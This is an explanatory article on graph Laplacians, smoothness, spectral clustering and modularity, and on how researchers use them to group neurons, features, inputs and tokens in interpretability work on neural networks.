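# Graph smoothness and spectral clustering in neural network interpretability

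## Why researchers group the parts of a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of a very large number of small, similar calculations. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets its numerical values, adjusting them example by example until the outputs are good. Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Some of this research borrows methods from the study of graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by edges. Researchers treat the network's internal units as nodes and draw edges between related units. They then look for groups of units, or train the network so that linked units behave alike, in the hope that the groups will turn out to be functional parts of the network.

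### Neurons, weights and layers

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −3 has a sum of −2, so its activation is 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are inputs to the next. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations vary with the network's input.

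Weights can be surprisingly easy to interpret. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. These curve detectors receive input from cruder ones in an earlier layer. Early detectors with a similar orientation have positive weights to the later neuron and excite it, while those with the opposite orientation have negative weights and inhibit it.

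A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It alternates between attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. "Neuron" here usually means a hidden unit of an MLP. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 14,336 of these neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total.

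### Reading one neuron at a time

Researchers can study a neuron by looking for what the inputs that activate it most have in common, but this works badly for some neurons. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no hidden theme connecting them. They called such neurons polysemantic and pointed out that these neurons make connections harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. They explained polysemantic neurons by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads a concept over many neurons that also do other things.

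Researchers began to dispute how bad the problem is in the autumn of 2026. In October, Cammarata withdrew *Zoom In*'s interpretation of the evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A 2023 OpenAI project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and tools, and Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on how far into the weak activations one looks.

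Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer quantitative evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (MLPs, only a few of which the model uses for each token), the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a judge model used to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

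Even if every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B had a correct description, the result would be a list of 459,000 entries in no useful order. The problem grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same tolerance of 2.9% extra loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose about twentyfold. Some knowledge is also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

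### Features as an alternative unit

Many researchers switched from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a weighted mixture of neurons (for example, 0.8 of one plus 0.6 of another). A good feature matches a pattern that a person can describe.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that finds such directions. It converts a list of activations x into an often much longer list of feature values z, and then rebuilds x from z. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active features. One common version of this sum is ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As a result, only a few features are active on any one input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show a "Byzantine Empire" feature that is active on a mention of Constantinople and on French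 and Spanish phrases about the eastern Roman empire.

A transcoder has a similar design but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders whose features can feed all later layers, with up to 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a smaller 18-layer test model, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts.

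Features have problems too. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with transcoder features in place of its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. Peng and colleagues review evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting concepts that researchers had named in advance. They argue that SAEs are useful when nobody knows the concepts beforehand. Anyone looking for a network's parts is in that position. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. The choice of unit is therefore unsettled, and work on grouping uses both neurons and features, since switching to features does not shorten the list of parts.

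### From single units to circuits

Attribution estimates how much a unit contributed to a particular output. One method that needs little compute multiplies a neuron's activation by the rate at which the log-probability of the predicted token changes with that activation. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, computed the size of this product for neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. An estimate based on this rate can be wrong when the activation changes a lot, so researchers check it by ablation. They switch the units off, usually by setting their activations to zero, and see how the output changes.

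Shilov and colleagues' most detailed case concerns the article "an". A model should favour words that begin with a vowel after "an", and they traced this behaviour to six neurons in six different layers. On 8,000 prompts that end in "an", they measured the effect of ablation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. They then kept the six, plus four neurons that rank high on more than a fifth of all prompts, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, which gave a median divergence of 0.053.

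The same case is a good argument for studying groups. In a follow-up on 100 prompts, Shilov and colleagues kept the rest of those layers off and removed the six neurons in every combination. Removing any one of them left the mean divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about where it was with all six in place, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. A researcher who tested these neurons one by one in that setting would have concluded that none of them mattered. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

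Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weighted edges between them. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects dog heads, with one pathway for heads that face left and a mirrored pathway for heads that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other over several layers, and later neurons combine them into a detector that works for both directions. For language models, Ameisen and colleagues draw a separate graph for each prompt. Their test model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph shows paths from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote their initials, to the output.

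### The grouping problem

Even after pruning, such a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges for one output token. Ameisen and colleagues grouped nodes by hand to make their graphs legible. They merged the three "digital" features into one "supernode" because all three mattered on this prompt only for the word's first letter, D, and fed the same later nodes. They also tried automatic clustering, but no automatic method covered the range of groupings their explanations needed.

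People generally understand complicated systems by their parts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares studying a network to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the goal is to recover routines and variables rather than a list of instructions. Writers in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, use an anatomical comparison. They say most research on circuits has looked at "tiny little veins", and wonder whether a network has anything like a heart or a brain region. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats the decomposition of networks as a core open problem because the obvious candidates for parts (neurons, parameters, attention heads) often don't match functional roles.

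Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability researchers have shifted from trying to decompose models completely towards work that could help AI safety within about 18 months, and towards describing models at different levels of abstraction. Groups of units, if they are real parts of the network, would provide one such level.

### Three claims behind the word "module"

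Researchers call a group of units a module for three different reasons. The units may be densely connected to each other and sparsely connected to the rest of the network. They may be active on the same inputs. Or they may jointly do one job, so that disabling them stops the network from doing it. Researchers can easily infer one of these properties from another, but that inference is often wrong.

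Features with a strong connection between them are not always active together. Ameisen and colleagues computed the fixed weights between transcoder features and found that two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Such a weight has no effect on how the model processes ordinary text. They call this interference and filter it out by multiplying the weights by co-activation statistics. As they acknowledge, this can also remove weights that matter, because a feature that silences another is seldom active at the same time as it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, so a graph of co-activity would tend to put the two far apart. It would also tend to separate the two halves of the dog-head circuit, which inhibit each other and respond to different images but serve one detector.

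Units can also be active together without sharing a job. Some neurons rank high on so many prompts that they coincide with nearly everything, so Shilov and colleagues weight each edge by how much more often two neurons rank high together than their separate frequencies predict. A subtler case occurs when a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Features for Jordan and features for sport are both active. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either set, the model's answer became much worse but the other set changed much less, which suggests that two parallel routes lead to the same output. Whether the two sets share a job depends on how finely one describes the job, which a clustering algorithm cannot determine.

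A cluster or community is any group an algorithm returns, regardless of what the group does. "Module" is a stronger term, and it fits the six "an" neurons because interventions tied them to an identifiable part of the model's computation.

### Borrowed tools

The methods for finding groups in neural networks were first developed for other problems. Graph signal processing extends ideas such as frequency and filtering from sound and images to values on the nodes of a graph. *Graph signal processing for machine learning* (Dong, Thanou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network of interacting proteins, with gene expression levels as the signal. The same mathematics applies when the nodes are neurons and the signal is their activations. It includes the graph Laplacian, a matrix used both to measure how smoothly a signal varies across edges and to divide a graph into clusters. Network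 science supplies other clustering methods and ways to score their results. Neuroscientists have long faced the same difficulty, since they must decide where one region ends and the next begins on a map of brain connections.

The groups these tools return depend partly on the researcher, who decides what an edge measures and how coarse the groups should be. Shilov and colleagues ran their clustering at six settings and got a different set of communities at each. At any one setting, the algorithm assigns each neuron to only one group, so a neuron that takes part in two mechanisms is grouped with only one of them, and they warn that the model's real organisation may differ. A clustering algorithm will also divide a graph whose edges are random. When researchers train a network so that neighbouring units behave alike, the training itself creates some of the grouping. Results of this kind therefore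 leave open whether the method created the groups it reports.

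## What it means for a signal to be smooth on a graph

On a small graph, one can use a few definitions from graph signal processing to calculate exactly how much grouping a method adds to data that had none. *Graph Signal Processing* (Leus, Marques and colleagues, 2023) traces the field's name to papers from about ten years earlier. *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (Shuman, Narang and colleagues, 2012), an early overview, lists neuronal, social, energy and transport networks among the settings where data sit on the nodes of a graph.

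### The Laplacian

A graph has N nodes, and each pair of nodes i and j has an edge weight Wᵢⱼ, which is zero when no edge joins them. These weights form the N × N adjacency matrix W. In the standard theory, no weight is negative and edges have no direction, so Wᵢⱼ = Wⱼᵢ. A node's degree dᵢ is the total weight of its edges, and D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W. A graph signal x assigns one number to each node.

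Suppose a graph has six nodes, where nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and a single edge joins node 3 to node 4. All seven edges have weight 1, so nodes 3 and 4 have degree 3 and the others have degree 2. The third row of the Laplacian L is (−1, −1, 3, −1, 0, 0). Multiplying this row by a signal x gives 3x₃ − x₁ − x₂ − x₄, which is the sum of the differences between the signal's value at node 3 and its values at the three neighbouring nodes.

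The usual measure of smoothness is the quadratic form x'Lx, where x' is the signal written as a row. Expanding it gives

x'Lx = Σᵢ dᵢxᵢ² − Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

Since dᵢ is the sum of Wᵢⱼ over j, the first term equals Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼxᵢ². W is symmetric, so this is the same as ½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ² + xⱼ²). Putting the two terms back together gives

x'Lx = ½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)².

The double sum counts every edge twice, so the factor of ½ makes each edge contribute its weight times the squared difference between the signal's values at its two ends. A small total means the signal is smooth.

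On the two triangles, the signal (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) changes only across the edge between nodes 3 and 4, so x'Lx = 1. The signal (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) changes across five of the seven edges, so x'Lx = 5. Both signals have three ones and three zeros, so they have the same mean and variance and differ only in which nodes have the ones. For any signal of zeros and ones, x'Lx is the total weight of the edges that join a one to a zero, which is why spectral clustering also uses L.

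Smoothness depends on the graph as well as the signal. If the triangles were 1-3-5 and 2-4-6, again with one edge between them, (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) would be the smooth signal, with x'Lx = 1. Doubling a signal quadruples x'Lx, so researchers often divide by the signal's energy, x'x, before comparing signals. But adding 10 to the value at every node leaves x'Lx unchanged and makes x'x much larger, so after this division a signal with a large constant part scores as very smooth on any graph.

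### Frequencies on a graph

An eigenvector of L is a signal u that L only rescales, so that Lu = λu for some number λ, its eigenvalue. L has N eigenvectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. For each, u'Lu = λ, so the eigenvalue is the eigenvector's smoothness score. The lowest eigenvalue is 0 and belongs to the constant signal. Each later eigenvector is the smoothest signal perpendicular to all the earlier ones. When the nodes form a ring, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves, and faster waves have larger eigenvalues. This is why eigenvalues are called graph frequencies.

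The two-triangle graph has eigenvalues 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The eigenvector for 0.44 is about (0.46, 0.46, 0.26, −0.26, −0.46, −0.46), positive on one triangle and negative on the other. One eigenvector for 3 has opposite values on nodes 1 and 2 and is zero elsewhere. In the roughest eigenvector, which has eigenvalue 4.56, nodes 3 and 4 have opposite signs, and each also has the opposite sign from the other two nodes in its triangle. The second-lowest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler value, measures how well connected the graph is. It is small here because only one edge joins the triangles, and removing that edge would reduce it to 0.

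If the columns of U are the eigenvectors of L, the graph Fourier transform of a signal x is x̂ = U'x. Each entry x̂ₘ is the amount of the m-th eigenvector in the signal, and x'Lx = Σₘ λₘx̂ₘ². The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.44 accounts for about 94% of the variation of (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) around its mean, but under 5% of that of (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0).

### Smoothing as a filter

A graph filter multiplies each of these amounts by a chosen factor, its gain, and rebuilds the signal. A low-pass filter has high gains at low frequencies and low gains at high ones. One of the most common versions comes from a compromise. Given a signal x, look for a signal y that stays close to x but is smoother on the graph, by minimising

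‖y − x‖² + a·y'Ly,

where the positive number a sets the price of roughness. The gradient with respect to y is 2(y − x) + 2aLy. Setting it to zero gives (I + aL)y = x, where I is the identity matrix, and so

y = (I + aL)⁻¹x.

The inverse exists because every eigenvalue of I + aL is at least 1, and the solution is a minimum because the expression is convex. The filter multiplies each eigenvector of L by 1/(1 + aλ), where λ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Dong and colleagues use this filter as an example of how to build relations between outputs into a regression model.

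With a = 1, the filter replaces the value at node 1 with a weighted average of all six values, with weights 15/32, 7/32, 6/32, 2/32, 1/32 and 1/32. The three nodes in node 1's triangle have seven eighths of the total weight.

Low-pass filtering is useful when the true signal is smooth and the noise is not. Stanković, Mandic and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Signal Processing*, simulated temperatures at road crossings in Minnesota, added noise and applied a low-pass filter over the road network. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 9.35 to 19.34 decibels, so the filter removed about nine tenths of the noise power. They state the assumption behind such distance-based weights, which is that the value at a node resembles the values at its neighbours. This assumption is safe for temperatures, but researchers studying a neural network often want to find out whether it holds for the network's units.

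### What the filter does to noise

Suppose the six values are white noise (independent random numbers with equal variance), so the data contain no groups. White noise spreads its variance evenly over the eigenvectors, so each of the five non-constant eigenvectors holds on average 20% of the non-constant variance. The filter multiplies the variance along each eigenvector by the square of its gain for that eigenvector. The gain is about 0.70 for the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.44, so its variance is multiplied by about 0.48. For each eigenvector with eigenvalue 3, the gain is 0.25 and the variance is multiplied by about 0.06.

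| Eigenvalue | Pattern | Gain (a = 1) | Share of non-constant variance before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all nodes equal | 1 | – | – |
| 0.44 | one triangle against the other | 0.70 | 20% | 68.7% |
| 3 (three patterns) | mostly differences within a triangle | 0.25 | 60% | 26.7% |
| 4.56 | node 3 against node 4 and both against their triangles | 0.18 | 20% | 4.6% |

About 69% of the remaining variation is now a contrast between the two triangles. With a = 10, the share is about 91%. Over many draws of the noise, the filtered values have a correlation of 0.80 between nodes 1 and 2 and 0.22 between nodes 1 and 6, so someone who saw only these values could reasonably conclude that the data fall into two groups. If the researcher had drawn the triangles as 1-3-5 and 2-4-6, the same noise would have produced those groups instead. Smoothing adds the graph's structure to the data,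 so groups found in smoothed data are evidence only to the extent that they are stronger than the groups the same filter produces from noise.

### Neurons as nodes

The most direct way to use these ideas to find a network's parts is to make every neuron a node. The signal is then the list of activations on one input, and it is smooth if strongly linked neurons have similar activations. For example, the activations (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) on the two-triangle graph would be smooth, with the neurons in one triangle active and those in the other inactive.

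Choosing the edges for a graph of neurons is difficult. Neurons in the same MLP layer have no connections to each other, and the weights between layers can be negative. A single edge of weight −1 gives x'Lx = −1 for the signal (1, 0), but an amount of roughness can't be negative. Researchers therefore usually derive the edges from the neurons' behaviour, as Shilov and colleagues did for Llama-3.1-8B. On their graph, a prompt would produce a smooth signal if neurons that usually matter together mattered to a similar degree on that prompt.

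A signal tends to look smooth on a graph built from that same signal. Stanković and colleagues describe a general method for building such a graph, which is to record the value at every node on many occasions, sum the squared differences between each pair of nodes, and give the pair a weight that shrinks as this sum grows. In a neural network layer, the nodes would be neurons and the occasions would be inputs. Averaged over those inputs, x'Lx is the sum of each pair's weight times its average squared difference, and the method makes the weights small where the differences are large. A low x'Lx on the same inputs is therefore nearly guaranteed. A low value on new inputs is more informative because it shows that the neurons' similarity is stable, though it doesn't establish that they share a function. Researchers can also add x'Lx to the training loss to penalise rough activations.

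### Inputs as nodes

Much of the early work that applied graph signals to neural networks used a different kind of node. In *MARGIN* (Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2017), the nodes are usually examples from a dataset, and the interesting ones are those where a signal is rough. The method applies a simple high-pass filter, subtracting a weighted combination of the neighbours' values from each node's own value, and scores the node by the square of the result.

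The two triangles show why this finds mistakes. Suppose the nodes are emails with the correct labels (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and somebody mislabels email 2, giving (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The smoothness score rises from 1 to 3. Subtracting the mean of the neighbours' labels from each node's label gives −1 at node 2, the value furthest from zero.

Anirudh and colleagues tested the idea on 4,138 emails from the Enron spam dataset after flipping 10% of the labels at random. They linked each email to its 20 nearest neighbours by word counts. Their signal was the share of an email's neighbours with a different label, which they expected to vary more smoothly than the labels. Averaged over ten repetitions, checking the 30% of emails with the highest scores found nearly 95% of the flipped labels. This was almost ten percentage points more than with influence functions, an established method that estimates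 how much each training example affects a model. Checking the same number of emails at random would have found about 30%.

In the spam test the graph came from the emails' words, so the result concerns the data more than any network. Another of their tests is closer to interpretability. They linked photographs of tabby cats and Great Danes by their features in the second-to-last layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and looked for images whose neighbours had the other label. The examples they show are mostly animals with a hidden face or a contorted pose. These usefully describe where the classifier gets confused, though they are a selection of pictures without a score. They also built a graph of image regions, linking those whose removal had a similar effect on AlexNet's prediction, to pick out small regions that mattered.

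In *Laplacian Networks*, Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018) built a graph of images for each layer of a network, weighting each edge by the similarity between the layer's representations of the two images. For each class, the signal is 1 on images in that class and 0 on the rest, so x'Lx is the total similarity between images in the class and images outside it. (The paper's formula for this sum omits the factor ½, which doubles the values but does not change their order.) In a trained classifier, this total should fall towards zero by the last layer, as the classes separate.

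They added a training penalty on how much the total changes from one layer to the next. The penalty makes signals become smooth more gradually, rather than rewarding smoothness itself, on the theory that a network that separates classes too abruptly distorts the region around the class boundary and overfits.

Lassance and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images, with ten networks for each setting. The penalty slightly reduced accuracy on clean images and improved it on images with random noise. Combining the penalty with Parseval training, an existing method that limits how much a layer can amplify small differences, gave the best results on noisy images and on images altered to fool the network. When they randomly dropped 40% of the neuron values, networks with the penalty were the most accurate, while Parseval training alone did worse than ordinary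 training. These results come from one architecture and one dataset, with settings tuned to both. They support using smoothness for robustness but don't directly show whether neurons form groups, since a cluster in either of these graphs is a set of inputs.

### Tokens as nodes

In 2025 and 2026 several groups applied the same mathematics to the tokens of a text. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the token takes from each. Researchers put the weights in a matrix, average it with its transpose to remove direction, average over the heads of a layer and use the result as W. The signal is the hidden state, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers that the model holds for each token. Computing x'Lx for each position in that list and adding the results gives the sum of Wᵢⱼ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖² over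 pairs of tokens, where Xᵢ is the hidden state of token i. This sum is small when tokens with strong attention between them have similar hidden states.

We should expect some smoothness here for any text, because attention is a weighted averaging over tokens. *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian* (2026) notes that many theoretical analyses treat attention as Laplacian smoothing. Smoothness is therefore informative when compared between texts. A common measure is the high-frequency energy ratio, the share of the hidden states' energy in the upper half of the eigenvectors. Its denominator includes the constant pattern, so a large component common to all tokens lowers the ratio on any graph.

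In the most controlled of these experiments, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, gave Llama-3.2-3B constant number sequences, sequences that repeat after 2 to 64 steps, and chaotic ones. Most came from the logistic map, xₜ₊₁ = r·xₜ(1 − xₜ), which can produce repeating or chaotic sequences depending on r. They used 20 sequences of each kind and contexts of 100 to 2,000 tokens. As the context grew, the high-frequency ratio fell most for the constant and short-period sequences and stayed high for the chaotic ones. The Fiedler value was lower for chaotic sequences. For sequences of period 64, it fell at first, as it did for the chaotic ones, then started rising at about 400 tokens, after roughly three full repetitions.

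Repetitive sequences contain few different tokens, which could by itself make their hidden states alike. To check this, Bao and colleagues shuffled the numbers, keeping the same tokens in the same proportions. The differences between the kinds of sequence became much weaker, so the order matters. However, the broad trends also appeared when they used only the attention or only the hidden states, so combining the graph and the signal sharpens a difference that either one shows alone. The clusters in their graphs are mostly continuous stretches of the number sequence, so they are parts of the input, not of the model. Bao and colleagues do not claim that these patterns cause the model's predictions.

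Other studies have tried to use such measures to detect errors, but the evidence is weaker. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) found rougher hidden states in GPT-2 models on false statements such as "Two plus two equals seven", but used only three runs per model. A detector based on the last layer's Fiedler value classified 71 of 80 test statements correctly, compared with 60 for a method based on the probability the model assigned to the text. Calling every statement factual would have been correct for 50, and Noël had tuned the detector's thresholds separately for each subject area. The direction of the effect also varied between models. On false statements with a semantic error, the Fiedler value rose from 0.77 to 0.81 in GPT-2 but fell from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B.

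*Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) applied similar measures to mathematical proofs in seven models and reported that a single threshold separates valid from invalid proofs with 86–96% accuracy. These figures depend heavily on the labels. In the original data, people wrote all 154 valid proofs and models wrote all 300 invalid ones, so a detector of human authorship would have done very well. Noël then relabelled as valid 33 to 51 proofs per model that the spectral method had classified as valid but the proof checker Lean had rejected. Many of these had failed for technical reasons such as a missing import, but in an audit of 51 such proofs, 13.7% were incomplete according to the model's own output. Changing labels only where they contradict a method necessarily raises the method's score. Under stricter cross-validation, which still used the new labels, accuracy was 83–86%.

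Noël's smaller control is more convincing. It compared human proofs with 40 versions damaged by deleting steps or substituting wrong lemmas. In Llama-3.2-1B, the damage raised the high-frequency ratio from 0.331 to 0.378, or about 1.1 standard deviations. Since the authorship was the same, the damage itself made the hidden states rougher, but a broken sequence of steps might do this even if the model didn't represent validity. The effect was weaker on informal mathematics, and a threshold set for one model was no better than chance on another.

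Some methods called "spectral" don't use patterns over the whole graph. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the largest Laplacian eigenvalues of each attention head. On questions from the TriviaQA dataset, it reached an AUROC of 0.889 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.843 for the same method without the Laplacian. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance.) But they kept the direction of attention, and since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, all the entries of their Laplacian above the diagonal are zero. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are its diagonal entries. Here, each one is the average attention a token receives minus its attention to itself, which is a useful statistic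 but doesn't measure clusters or smooth patterns.

Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, found that answer length confounds much of this work. On the hallucination benchmark HaluEval, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.96, and in GPT-2 the second eigenvalue correlated with length at 0.78. Controlling for length lowered the scores of spectral measures by up to 0.28. Some signal remained, with scores between 0.62 and 0.84, but its direction reversed between HaluEval and the MedHallu benchmark, so a user would need labelled examples to know how to interpret it. Noël's proof results seem less exposed to this problem, because their accuracy was at least 87% in every band of proof length.

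Dahlem and colleagues also proved that no measure computed from W alone, including x'Lx and the Fiedler value for a given signal x, can distinguish token A reading from token B from the reverse. The attention matrices for the two cases are transposes of each other, and averaging either one with its own transpose gives the same W. Direction is lost in the same way in graphs of neurons or features whenever a researcher replaces directed influence with undirected edges to use the standard Laplacian.

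## How algorithms divide a graph into groups

The cut is the total weight of the edges between two groups of nodes, and x'Lx equals the cut when the signal x is one on one group and zero on the other. Searching for the smallest cut is one way to look for groups, but there is no agreed definition of a group to check the result against. For this reason, Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, call the search for communities an ill-defined problem. Most algorithms score possible divisions and look for one that scores well, so the score acts as the definition of a group.

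### The normalised cut

The smallest cut often separates one weakly connected node from everything else. Suppose a seventh node is connected to node 1 of the two joined triangles by an edge of weight 0.5. Separating that node from the rest cuts a weight of 0.5, while separating the triangles cuts a weight of 1.

The normalised cut avoids this by dividing the cut by the volume of each group, which is the sum of its nodes' degrees. For two groups A and B,

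Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B).

In the original six-node graph, the natural split cuts one edge and each triangle has a volume of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so the normalised cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.286. With the seventh node attached, removing that node gives a normalised cut of 0.5/0.5 + 0.5/14.5 = 1.03, while separating the triangles gives 1/8 + 1/7 = 0.27, so the natural split now has the lower value. With more than two groups, the normalised cut has one such term per group.

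The score can also be described by a random walk, as von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. A walker moves from node to node, choosing each edge with probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, a walker in one triangle crosses to the other on one step in seven. The normalised cut is the sum of the crossing probabilities in the two directions.

A group with no edges to the rest of the graph adds nothing to the normalised cut, however small the group is. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) sometimes got normalised cuts near zero because a few neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest of the network. They retrained those networks because the score gave no information about the other neurons.

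### From the cut to the eigenvectors

Finding the division with the lowest normalised cut is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large graph. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead. The first step is to write a division as a signal f with only two values:

fᵢ = √(vol(B)/vol(A)) for nodes in A, and fᵢ = −√(vol(A)/vol(B)) for nodes in B.

On the two triangles the volumes are equal, so f is 1 on one triangle and −1 on the other. In general, the squared difference between the two values is

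vol(B)/vol(A) + vol(A)/vol(B) + 2 = vol(V) · (1/vol(A) + 1/vol(B)),

where vol(V) is the volume of the whole graph. Only edges between the groups contribute to f'Lf, so f'Lf equals the cut times this quantity, which is vol(V) · Ncut(A, B). It is also easy to check that f'Df = vol(V), and therefore

Ncut(A, B) = f'Lf / f'Df.

For the two triangles this gives 4/14, which is 2/7 again. The signal also satisfies Σᵢ dᵢfᵢ = 0.

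The second step drops the requirement that f has only two values. Among all signals with Σᵢ dᵢfᵢ = 0, the one that minimises f'Lf / f'Df is the eigenvector of Lf = λDf with the second-lowest eigenvalue. The lowest eigenvalue belongs to the constant signal, which the condition excludes. On the two triangles, the second eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1, −1) and its eigenvalue is 0.205. This is below 2/7 because the second step allows more signals. The entries are positive on one triangle and negative on the other, so their signs recover the two groups.

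For k groups, the same argument leads to the k eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues. Each node's values in those eigenvectors serve as its k coordinates, and the k-means algorithm groups the nodes by these coordinates. It starts with k centres, assigns each node to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its nodes, and repeats until nothing changes. If the graph consists of k disconnected pieces, all nodes in a piece have the same coordinates and the grouping is trivial. Adding a few weak edges between the pieces moves the coordinates only slightly.

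Converting the real numbers back into groups can make the result much worse. Von Luxburg describes a ladder-shaped graph with some rungs missing, on which clustering with the plain Laplacian cuts lengthwise through the remaining rungs. With 400 nodes it cuts 100 edges, although cutting two would also divide the graph into equal halves. There is still a guarantee for two groups. Let h be the smallest possible ratio of the cut to the volume of the smaller group. Cheeger's inequality states that λ/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2λ), and some threshold on the second eigenvector always gives a division whose ratio is within the upper limit. This guarantee is loose. For the two triangles, h is 0.14 and the limits are 0.10 and 0.64. The tutorial's conclusion that the method has no guarantee at all is therefore too strong, and *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) warns that some of the tutorial's claims about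 guarantees are incorrect.

### Modularity, Louvain and Leiden

The modularity score Q compares a division with what chance would produce. For a graph with m edges,

Q = Σ_c [e_c/m − (d_c/2m)²],

where e_c is the number of edges inside group c and d_c is the sum of its nodes' degrees. The first term is the share of edges inside the group. The second is the share to expect if somebody cut every edge in the middle and joined the 2m loose ends at random, since each end belongs to group c with probability d_c/2m. This random graph, the configuration model, keeps each node's degree and randomises who its neighbours are. In a weighted graph, total weights replace the counts.

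Splitting the graph into its two triangles gives e_c = 3 and d_c = 7 for each group, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.357. Putting all six nodes in one group gives Q = 0, and putting each in its own group gives Q = −0.17. Unlike spectral clustering, maximising Q doesn't require the researcher to choose the number of groups.

Maximising Q exactly is NP-hard too, so researchers use fast approximate methods. The Louvain algorithm starts with every node in its own community and moves one node at a time to the neighbouring community that raises Q most. On the two triangles, node 1 gains 0.10 by joining node 2. Node 3 would then gain 0.16 by joining nodes 1 and 2, but only 0.05 by joining node 4. When no single move raises Q, the algorithm collapses each community into one node and repeats the process on the smaller graph. In this example it would then stop, because merging the two triangles lowers Q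 by 0.357.

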